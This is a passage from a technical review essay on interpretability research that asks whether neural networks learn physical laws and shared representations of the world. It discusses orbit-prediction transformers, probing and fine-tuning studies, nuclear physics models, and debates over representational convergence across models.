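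The comparison was not entirely fair, because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which the network could not infer from the positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including the force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Two of their other results avoid the problem. In the Solar System test, they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the task. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements around each other should reveal both masses. The formula for that network was m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

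### Whether orbits reveal the force

Even a perfect, endless record of an orbit may not determine the force behind it. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance, using units in which both give an acceleration of 1 at radius 1. An object that starts there with a speed of 1, at right angles to the pull, follows the same circle under either law. But an object released from rest at radius 2 accelerates at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring-like pull. Yuan and Liu prove that, under fairly general conditions, researchers can recover the true law to any desired accuracy if and only if every pair of candidate laws gives different results in at least one available experiment.

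The network had enough evidence to rule out a spring-like pull, because many orbits in the simulated solar systems were clearly elliptical. Gravity puts the star at one focus of the ellipse, while a spring-like pull would put it at the centre.

The network may not have needed to represent forces to make its predictions. Vafa and colleagues explain in an appendix that they produced each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a known ellipse at any time, so their program did not calculate forces step by step. If "mechanism" means the procedure that generated the data, a network that worked with ellipses would be closer to it than one that worked with forces. Force is the right target if "mechanism" means the physics that the program represented.

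### A distorted map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the network received its data. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than any other pair, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. They trained linear probes on the vectors that represent these tokens in the network Vafa and colleagues had released. The probes recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86, and the positions they recovered for a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds.

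The researchers then trained small transformers on simple waves to find out when a good map forms. If V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens, the probe's shortfall followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Lengthening the token vectors beyond about eight numbers hardly helped, but reducing the number of intervals from 7,000 to 128 greatly improved the map.

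Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", since a network that cannot compute distances cannot compute a force that depends on them. This seems too strong, because they probed only the vectors at the network's input, and later layers could still compute the distances. The network's near-perfect predictions suggest that some part of it handled positions well.

A network can also receive coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that the input already contains the map. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues trace the difference to accumulated errors. When a network predicts a long path, it builds on its own earlier predictions, and small mistakes can grow until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies off. Liu's team added random noise to the input positions during training, so that the networks learned to handle imperfect positions.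 With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens, whatever the amount of training data.

### Two positions or a hundred

These changes improved the predictions but did not make the network use Newton's force. Whether it did depended on the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use.

Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network knows the acceleration a, because for a short time step Δt

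next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + aΔt².

Suppose a planet moves around a circle of radius 1 at a speed of 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the centre, which moves the prediction inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199). This is correct to three decimal places. A network given only the last two positions has to calculate something like this correction, whereas one given a hundred could fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

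Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths on orbits around a star of fixed mass. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for properties of the ellipse, such as its length, its width and the direction of the planet's closest approach to the star. These are the best R² values from any layer:

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
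| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these lengths, the networks changed gradually from one kind of representation to the other.

The networks with longer contexts also predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects an ellipse fitted to many positions less than a force calculated from two. The researchers obtained the force law by withholding most of the planet's history from the network, which made its predictions worse. This is the clearest case so far against the view that better prediction leads to the mechanism, at least if the mechanism is the force.

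A defender of that view could answer that an ellipse describes a lone planet perfectly well. If the star's mass is fixed, the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and the reverse is also true. Either description is enough to predict the planet's motion, so minimising the loss does not favour one over the other. The difference would matter if a second star came close, because the ellipse would then keep changing while the law of force stayed the same. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to perform better in situations outside its training data, but they did not test this.

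The probe's R² of 0.9 is hard to judge without knowing how well a probe would do on the positions alone. Two exact positions and the time between them already determine the ellipse, so the short-context network had enough information to calculate both the force and the ellipse. The experiment shows which of the two each network made easier for a probe to read. Liu and colleagues did not change the encoded force or ellipse to see whether the predicted path changed too.

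A context of two positions would also be too short for most other tasks. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu (2026) considers hard limits on context undesirable where long-term consistency matters, as in video generation. He suggests encouraging some of a transformer's attention heads to work locally in time while others use the whole history.

### What fine-tuning may destroy

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original test was at fault, because fine-tuning can overwrite the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer, but kept its weights fixed and trained a linear probe to read the force from a late layer. Their 50 test sets came from simulations whose settings, such as the star's mass, lay outside the range used in training.

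| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the positions themselves | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the fixed network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The trained network had evidently made the force much easier to read than it was in the raw positions. The correlation of 0.91 may be slightly inflated, because Internò and colleagues chose the layer by comparing results on the same 50 test sets. It corresponds to an R² of 0.83 at best, well below the 0.999 in the short-context network.

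They then examined what fine-tuning had changed. Activity in the later layers was very different from before. In the units whose weights changed most, activity correlated less with the planet's speed and distance, by about 0.15, but just as strongly with mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. A network could do well on such narrow data without keeping everything it had learned about motion.

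This explanation fits the Solar System test, which had only one star, but not the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different stars. A fall of 0.15 in a correlation also seems too small to mean that the network no longer represents the planet's distance.

Internò and colleagues also report that the fixed network yields the inverse-square law. Symbolic regression on their probe's output gave 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass. They describe the formula as "still an approximation", and it differs from Newton's law, in which the masses multiply 1/r² instead of appearing in a separate term. The probe was trained on the true forces, so its output would contain some trace of 1/r² whenever it worked reasonably well. The formula therefore adds little evidence beyond the correlation of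 0.91.

They have more convincing evidence that fine-tuning can also mislead by making a network look better than it is. They trained several networks to predict a simulated supernova, and all did badly. A linear probe on the best of these estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of about 140 per cent. Fine-tuning a whole network reduced the error to 18 per cent. The network had learned the new task during the test, so the result is weak evidence of what it had learned beforehand.

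The orbit studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. A probe can read the force moderately well from a network trained on orbits, but this does not show that the network would use the force. When fine-tuned on new tasks, the network does not rely on it. The original test measured only this reliance, so its results do not show that the force was absent from the network.

It is unclear how much of this result is due to the fine-tuning. If a linear probe can find the force in the network's activity, fine-tuning could have found it too, so its failure to do so is informative. But the fine-tuning settings evidently matter, since changing only the last layer gave a correlation of 0.65. Further work could test whether gentler fine-tuning on varied systems still produces a different law for each sample. A more useful test would be to change the force encoded in the activity and check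 whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

### Energy that a network encodes but does not use

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran interventions of this kind for *conserved quantities*, which stay constant while a system moves, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next angle and speed from the current ones. A linear probe could then read the energy perfectly from the network's activity.

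To test whether the network used the energy, the researchers took its activity for one state of the pendulum and replaced only the component along the probe's direction with the value from another state. They then measured the correlation between the two states' difference in energy and the change in the output. A correlation of 0 means no consistent effect, and 1 means that the output follows the inserted energy. For the pendulum's next state, the correlation was −0.01.

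Then they kept the same activity but trained a new readout to give a different answer, the highest angle that the pendulum would reach. This angle depends directly on the energy, and the correlation rose to 0.97. They repeated the comparison on other systems:

| System | Quantity | R² of the probe | Effect on the next state | Effect on the new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
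| Object pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Planet under gravity | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B, a fluid model with 158 million parameters | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

This is probably because the angle and speed already determine the pendulum's next state, so the network can predict it without using energy. Energy becomes useful when the task requires something that depends on it, which is why Liao and Cao conclude that the objective determines whether a network uses what it encodes.

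The left half of this comparison is more informative than the right. The new readout learned to extract an energy-like quantity from fixed activity, much as the probe had done, so it was likely to respond to the probe's direction. A stronger test would train whole networks on each objective from the start. A network may also encode the same quantity along several directions, so changing only one could miss some of the network's use of energy. But the effect on the next state stayed near zero when Liao and Cao changed 5 or 16 directions at once.

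Liao and Cao's rule has an exception for quantities that are weighted sums of the outputs, which they treat separately. For example, an object's momentum is proportional to its velocity, so if the network predicts velocity, changing the encoded momentum will tend to change the prediction whether or not momentum has a special role in the network.

They also compared 12 networks on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly in all 12, but six of them relied on the shortcut and were right only 14 per cent of the time when it stopped working. The other six were always right. The intervention distinguished the two groups, but the probe did not. The reported correlation of 0.97 between the intervention measure and accuracy mostly reflects the gap between these groups, so it is less impressive than it looks.

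The result for gravity is relevant to the orbit dispute because a planet's energy determines the length of its ellipse. A network can therefore encode a property of the ellipse without using it to predict the next position. Liao and Cao's network received the planet's complete state, whereas the long-context transformer had to combine a history of positions. The transformer may well use the ellipse it encodes for this reason, but its high probe scores do not establish that it does.

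### Conserved energy in a video model

A network that receives only video has to infer a pendulum's speed from several frames. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) used 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum to train DreamerV3, a model that predicts video from a compact internal state. Bao then searched the model's activity for a conserved quantity, without using any information about angle, speed or energy.

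The search considered combinations of 1,819 terms, each a product of up to four numbers that summarise the activity. For each combination it calculated

(average variance within a film) / (total variance across all films).

A quantity that stays at 2 throughout one film and at 5 throughout another scores 0, while one that varies as much within a film as across the whole collection scores close to 1. The search kept the best few combinations and selected among them by how well they matched the direction in which the model's state moved.

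In three trained models, the quantity Bao's search found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the pendulum's energy. That alone proves little, because the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 in six untrained models. Energy is almost the only quantity that stays constant within each film but differs between films, so the search can find it even from an untrained model's scrambled encoding of the frames. Bao's better evidence comes from models trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy. The search found nothing comparable in those models, and its best candidate varied about 2,400 times as much within a film as the quantity found without friction.

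The trained models did not fully respect the quantity they had learned. It stayed nearly constant while they received real frames, but drifted when they had to continue a film by themselves. Bao corrected the drift at every step. If C(z) is the quantity for internal state z and C₀ is its starting value, the correction is

z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C(z) / |∇C(z)|²,

where ∇C(z) is the direction in which C increases fastest. With α = 0.4, each step removes about 40 per cent of the drift.

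This reduced the error over 50 predicted frames by between 2.9 and 3.5 per cent. Holding a randomly chosen combination constant usually increased the error, with a median increase of 54 per cent. But in one of the three models, some random combinations reduced the error more than the energy-like one did, the best by 22 per cent. Bao also fitted the quantity and tested the correction on the same films. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that the model's failure to conserve energy contributes to its errors.

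It does show that a model's outputs can violate a law that its internal state partly captures. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested larger video models and found that they had learned physical laws to varying degrees. It similarly argues that a wrong video does not necessarily mean the model has failed to learn the law.

### Features in fluid models

In fluids, the quantities of interest are spread over a whole region, and it is easier to mistake part of the input for a discovery. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict a turbulent layer of gas and used a linear probe to read the gas's total internal energy. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave an energy density of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the current energy could be computed without any network by multiplying the pressure at every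 point by 1.5 and adding up the results.

Internò and colleagues compared their probe of the network with one trained on the raw input. The raw-input probe reached a correlation of 0.32, against 0.83 for the network probe. However, the raw-input probe had to learn a separate weight for every point in the gas, while the network probe used the same weights at every point and added up the results. A fairer baseline would apply that simpler probe to the raw pressure. For a simulated red giant star, the formula also included a term for the gas's outward and inward motion. This makes it more interesting than a formula that is just a multiple of the pressure, although the gas's density and velocity were inputs too.

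In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) examined a much larger model without deciding in advance which formula to expect. The model, Polymathic AI's Walrus, is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 19 kinds of simulation, from stars to ordinary fluids. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers. The autoencoder re-expressed the layer's 2,816 numbers using 22,528 features, only 32 of which were active at a time.

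Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and curl up into vortices. To judge which features might matter, they used *enstrophy*, a measure of how much the fluid is spinning locally, added up over the whole area. In one simulation, the total activity of the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. By shuffling the time steps, they estimated that a correlation above 0.30 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

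About a tenth of the features passed that threshold, which makes the best match less remarkable. Shuffling also removes any gradual trend, so a feature that merely rises or falls during the simulation could pass if enstrophy also rises or falls. The researchers conclude that a correlation with one physical quantity is not enough to identify the features that matter.

Early in two simulations with different settings, the same features were active in similar regions, such as one side of a boundary between layers. Later these patterns of activity broke up or moved elsewhere, even where the fluid contained vortices of similar shape. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no stable match between the features and familiar physical quantities.

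This may reflect the method as much as Walrus, because the researchers examined one layer with one sparse autoencoder and checked correlations without intervening. They cite a 2025 study by Fear and colleagues that instead steers Walrus by adding chosen directions to its activity, and its title describes the result as "causal control" of concepts. Walrus's predictions looked right to the eye after one step but contained too little energy at medium scales and too much at small ones.

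### A helix of atomic nuclei

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, had more success with a smaller network trained largely on laboratory measurements. An atomic nucleus consists of Z protons and N neutrons. The network received Z and N as arbitrary tokens, with no information about their numerical order, and had to predict properties such as the nucleus's *binding energy*, the energy needed to take it apart. The data covered 3,363 nuclei.

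Physicists have long approximated binding energy with a formula based on a picture of the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With A = Z + N, it is

E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ.

The first term grows with the volume of the nucleus. The next three subtract energy for particles at the surface, for the repulsion between protons and for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The last term, δ, depends on whether Z and N are even or odd, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. The constants a₁ to a₄ come from fitting the formula to measurements.

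Kitouni and colleagues plotted the network's vectors for the numbers along their main directions of variation and found a helix, with the numbers roughly in order. A network trained on values from the formula instead of measurements produced a similar helix. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, which resembles the effect of the volume term. The network also separated even numbers from odd ones, as the pairing term would suggest.

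These patterns had little to do with how well a network fitted its training data. All the networks fitted the training nuclei to within tens of kiloelectronvolts, which is very accurate for energies that can exceed a million kiloelectronvolts. But the networks whose vectors were better ordered, and separated even from odd more clearly, made smaller errors on nuclei they had not seen.

Kitouni and colleagues then compared the main patterns of activity in the network's last hidden layer with the terms that physicists use. The largest pattern resembled the volume term and a smaller one resembled the pairing term. Another had a staircase shape that is not in the liquid-drop formula. It resembled a correction from the shell model, a later theory that explains why nuclei with certain "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are especially stable.

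The match with the volume term is weak evidence, because any accurate network must produce energies that rise with the size of the nucleus. The staircase is stronger evidence, because the same predictions could be divided up in many other ways. However, Kitouni and colleagues searched a collection of patterns and a collection of terms for pairs that were similar overall, and such a search will tend to find some attractive matches. They did check that the network's leading patterns mattered to its predictions, and it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the rest.

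The structures that appeared also depended on the training tasks. The helix formed only in networks that predicted binding energy, and the split between even and odd numbers was clearest in those that predicted the energy needed to remove particles. Training on all the properties together improved the predictions of each one, as we would expect from the argument about many tasks.

The liquid-drop formula is closer to Kepler's laws than to Newton's, because it summarises how binding energy varies from nucleus to nucleus without calculating the forces between the particles. In the shell model, the magic numbers arise because protons and neutrons fill a series of energy levels, much as electrons do in an atom. The staircase shows that the network learned where the magic numbers fall, but Kitouni and colleagues did not test whether the network represents the energy levels that cause them.

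## Whether larger models come closer to the structure of the world

If varied tasks and greater capacity push networks towards the mechanism behind their data, the largest models should be closest to it. The latent variables behind the internet's text and photographs are unknown, so this is hard to check directly, and many researchers compare large models with each other instead. If models trained on different kinds of data organise the same things in the same way, one natural explanation is that the similarity comes from the world behind the data.

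### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as models grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data, whichever kind of data they receive. They compare pictures and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners know the outside world only from the shadows it casts on a wall. Part of their case rests on the arguments from many tasks and from simplicity. They also argue that a larger network, whatever its architecture, is more likely to be able to reach the best solution because it can compute more functions.

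They also describe what models might converge on, using an idealised network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. After perfect training, the similarity between its representations of a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose lightning occurs in 1 per cent of moments, thunder in 1 per cent, and both in 0.5 per cent. If they were independent, they would coincide in only 0.01 per cent of moments, so the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.9. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for words. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities.

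This quantity does not depend on which event comes first. A network that matched it perfectly would represent that lightning and thunder occur together, but not that lightning causes thunder. So even complete convergence of this kind would leave out the rules by which one state of the world leads to another.

To measure agreement between real models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they listed the ten others whose pictures a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten others whose captions a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of entries that the two lists have in common, which would be about 0.01 for unrelated models.

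Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that a language model and a vision model shared, on average, between one and two of the ten nearest neighbours each listed for an item. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. They also accept that some information exists in only one kind of data, since no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech.

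### Removing chance similarity

Large models can appear more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons, width and depth. Many measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare all the similarities between inputs in one network with those in another. On a fixed set of inputs, the CKA score between two sets of random activity rises with the number of units. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and deeper models have more, which makes a high best score more likely by chance.

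Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They set the zero point at a threshold that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if this is negative. If the observed score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, for example, the corrected score is 0.125.

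Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's CKA score and its capability rank from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured similarity by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

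### Larger comparison sets

The models may agree on neighbours only at a coarse level. With only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two models reasonably pick different pictures.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by drawing the neighbours from larger sets. For one vision model and one language model, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this fall. When the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the set, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable too.

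Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent. The neighbourhoods that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues are therefore broad, and Koepke and colleagues argue that both studies detected models agreeing on categories but arranging the members of each category differently. Neither richer captions nor stronger language models closed the gap. In the original test with 1,024 pictures, agreement rose with capability but levelled off for recent models.

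Part of the disagreement may come from the captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a single caption reflects both the scene and one person's choice of words. The choice of words adds noise that lowers the score, so a low score can underestimate how similarly the models represent the scene.

### Agreement before the answer

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) objects that reporting only the best-matching layers hides where in the models the agreement arises. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) investigated this in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The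 average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

The contrast is probably less clear than it looks from these numbers. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The last layers also prepare tokens from each model's own vocabulary, so they could differ between models even if the reasoning were the same. Untrained models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so the high score in early layers may not reflect anything the models learned.

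They also found that models agreed more on problems that most of them failed. This is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because if models agree because they represent reality well, they should agree most where they succeed. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. School mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have less room to differ. This is the argument from many tasks on a small scale, and would explain why convergence depends on the subject.

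### Agreement with each other and with the world

Models could also agree without being right. Konda's 50 networks agreed about nearly every elliptic curve while relying partly on a heuristic. Shared training data can also produce such agreement. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, objects in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. Most of what people encounter is harder to translate from one form to another.

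*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes a more general objection, based on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity usually occurs when a network receives a picture of a dog, but also occurs when it receives a dim picture of a horse. The pattern might represent dogs, in which case the horse is an error, or it might represent anything that looks roughly like a dog. A second network with the same pattern would respond to both pictures in the same way, so agreement between the networks cannot show which of these the pattern represents.

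Landau and Keren think the answer depends on how later parts of the network use the activity and how it contributes to success and failure. Finding this out requires interventions like those researchers have used on Othello-GPT, and similarity scores cannot replace them. Models may well converge on similar useful structures, as the modest version of the hypothesis holds. Landau and Keren deny only that this alone shows convergence on reality.

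### The defenders' replies

Phillip Isola, a co-author of the original paper, told Quanta Magazine that science aims "to find the universals", so cases where models agree explain more than those where they differ. Other researchers have proposed new measures, explanations and training methods.

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare directions instead of neighbours. Two models might represent "dog" and "cat" in different places and still agree on the direction from one to the other. The researchers standardised the activity of 44 vision and language models and rotated each pair of models into the best match. They measured the cosine of the angle between corresponding directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For directions between concepts, the average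 was 0.91 for two language models, 0.73 for two vision models and 0.49 for a language model and a vision model. Untrained networks scored close to 0.

A cosine of 0.49 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, so models trained on different kinds of data agree far more than they would by chance, but only loosely. For individual captioned photographs, the cosine was only about 0.30. The two studies are compatible because each concept is an average over its members, which removes the detail within categories where Koepke and colleagues found disagreement.

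Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain why different models might place the same objects near each other but at different distances. In their account, a model represents an object as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of its attributes. Dogs and wolves share many attributes, such as having fur and four legs, so any good model will place them close together. The exact distances differ because models weight the attributes differently. The account also treats limited training data as a source of noise. Consistent with this, they found that models' representations match more closely for common words than for rare ones.

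*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) presents a theorem about joint-embedding networks, such as LeJEPA, which learn from pairs of related observations. Suppose one network trains on pictures and another on text, and both receive pairs that relate the same states of the world in the same way. Their losses are then identical when written in terms of those states. If that loss has only one best solution, apart from rotations, both networks must reach it.

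Next-token prediction meets this condition poorly. In their analysis, it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two parts share wording and style as well as a subject. Wording and style have no counterpart in a picture, so a network that represents them has less capacity for what pictures and text have in common.

The experiments support this explanation. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model with 109 million parameters on texts from 940 million web images, pairing different descriptions of the same scene. Its neighbour score with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, was 0.184. The best language model they tested, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154. On the same texts, the paired method needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the agreement that next-token prediction reached with 900 million.

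This supports convergence, but not the claim that size causes it. The small model did better because the way its training paired texts indicated which descriptions belonged to the same scene, which ordinary text rarely does. The theorem also assumes that each observation fully determines the state of the world, which a caption does not. The score of 0.184 is still fewer than two neighbours in ten, and it was measured on the same 1,024 pictures that Koepke and colleagues consider too few.

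### Arithmetic by angles or by rules

Similarity scores do not show how a model works out an answer. This is easier to study in arithmetic, where the correct rules are known. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 accounts of how language models do arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language models use trigonometry to do addition*, describe numbers as points on a helix. A model can then add two numbers by combining their angles on the helix, much as small networks do in modular addition. Nikankin and co-authors, in *Arithmetic without algorithms*, instead describe a "bag of heuristics", in which individual units respond to simple patterns, such as a number in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and together produce the answer.

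To compute 47 + 38, a model might use one heuristic that favours results in the eighties and another that favours results ending in 5, which together give 85. On a helix with ten numbers per turn, 47 is seven tenths of the way round and 38 is eight tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, the position of numbers ending in 5, and the height on the helix gives the approximate size.

The two accounts may therefore overlap, since a unit that responds to results ending in 5 could get that information from an angle on the helix. The accounts differ on whether one procedure covers every sum or many partial rules happen to cover most of them. Neither requires carrying a 1, which fits the earlier evidence that Llama 3.1 8B may not do so.

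### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Sasaki and colleagues looked for signs of partial rules in a task where such rules should fail in a predictable way. They asked seven language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which of two quantities was larger. An exact method can use logarithms. With r for the number and s for the size of the unit, the first quantity is larger if

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂ > 0.

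When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m using base-10 logarithms, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. A cruder method would use only the facts that 110 is more than 1.2 and that a metre is more than a centimetre. These facts favour opposite answers, so the result would depend on which one the method weighted more heavily.

The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less so when they were close. To find out which method the models resembled, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer, using different information about the quantities. These are the R² values for Qwen3-4B on metric lengths, where "close" means that the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter:

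| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total from the formula | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Each length converted to a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Exact differences in number and in unit | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The crude cues predicted the model's preferences best, especially in close comparisons. The other models and units showed the same general pattern, so the heuristics persisted as models got larger, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

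Sasaki and colleagues also swapped activity between inputs. Swaps aimed at the difference in numbers and the difference in units changed the answers as intended more often than swaps aimed at the two converted lengths. This suggests that the model compares numbers and units separately. The evidence that it uses crude cues comes from the predictions in the table. The swaps do not show this, because adding the two exact differences always gives the right answer.

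The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their working. A model that can write out its working could first convert 110 cm to 1.1 m, and would then only have to compare 1.1 with 1.2. A model that relies on heuristics when it answers in a single step could therefore still answer reliably when it takes many steps.

### One concept stored several times

A language model's training data can state the same fact in English and Swahili, or in an encyclopaedia article and a quiz. Ideally the model would store that fact once. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) tested this with an extreme case. They made up to eight copies of a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and gave each copy, or code, its own token numbers. A word that was token 500 in the first code was token 16,884 in the second. Each piece of training text appeared in one of the codes,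 which had the same grammar and meaning but no tokens in common.

A model that discovered this could use everything it learned from one code in all the others. The models mostly failed to do so. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss with eight codes as with one. For a model with 15 million parameters, the final loss rose from 3.93 with one code to 4.09 with two and 4.24 with four. Using more than one code also hurt models with about a billion parameters.

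Learning English slowed down when the second code contained English or Russian, but not when it contained random tokens. The models were evidently using capacity to learn the same structure again.

When the copies of each token started with identical vectors, the model learned as fast as it did with one code, even though training could have moved the copies apart. Gradient descent could therefore keep a shared solution, but it did not find one from a random start. Training also missed an orderly solution in the skull experiment, but this model had varied and plentiful data, about 131 billion tokens of web text.

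Howe and Wingate then included passages that appeared in two codes, one after the other. The models learned to translate between the codes almost perfectly, but with only a few codes they still did not share what they had learned across them. With eight codes, they began to share it once translations made up enough of the training data, which for the billion-parameter model was between a quarter and a half. With weight decay, a smaller model began sharing at six codes instead of eight.

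Howe and Wingate do not explain why more codes help. Perhaps a model has enough capacity for two copies of a language but not eight. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues has a similar threshold for the number of tasks.

Real languages share names, numbers and borrowed words, so models should find it easier to connect them than these artificial codes. But Howe and Wingate found signs of the same problem in more natural data:

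- Models with 87 to 620 million parameters learned from English and Chinese Wikipedia. Early in training, they did only slightly better with a shared vocabulary than with a separate one for each language.
- A model with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people. It recalled 84 per cent of them when it trained only on biographies. When it also trained on questions and answers about the same facts, it recalled 19 per cent in the biography format, although it answered nearly all the questions correctly. Separate vocabularies for the two formats raised the 19 per cent to 52.

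These models are tiny by current standards, and most of the experiments used a single random start. Howe and Wingate's evidence about frontier models is less direct. They cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues, which found that such models often fail to recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia gives it only in another. This does not prove that the models store facts separately for each language, because a model might store a fact once and still fail to retrieve it when asked in the other language.

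### Mathematics at the edge of knowledge

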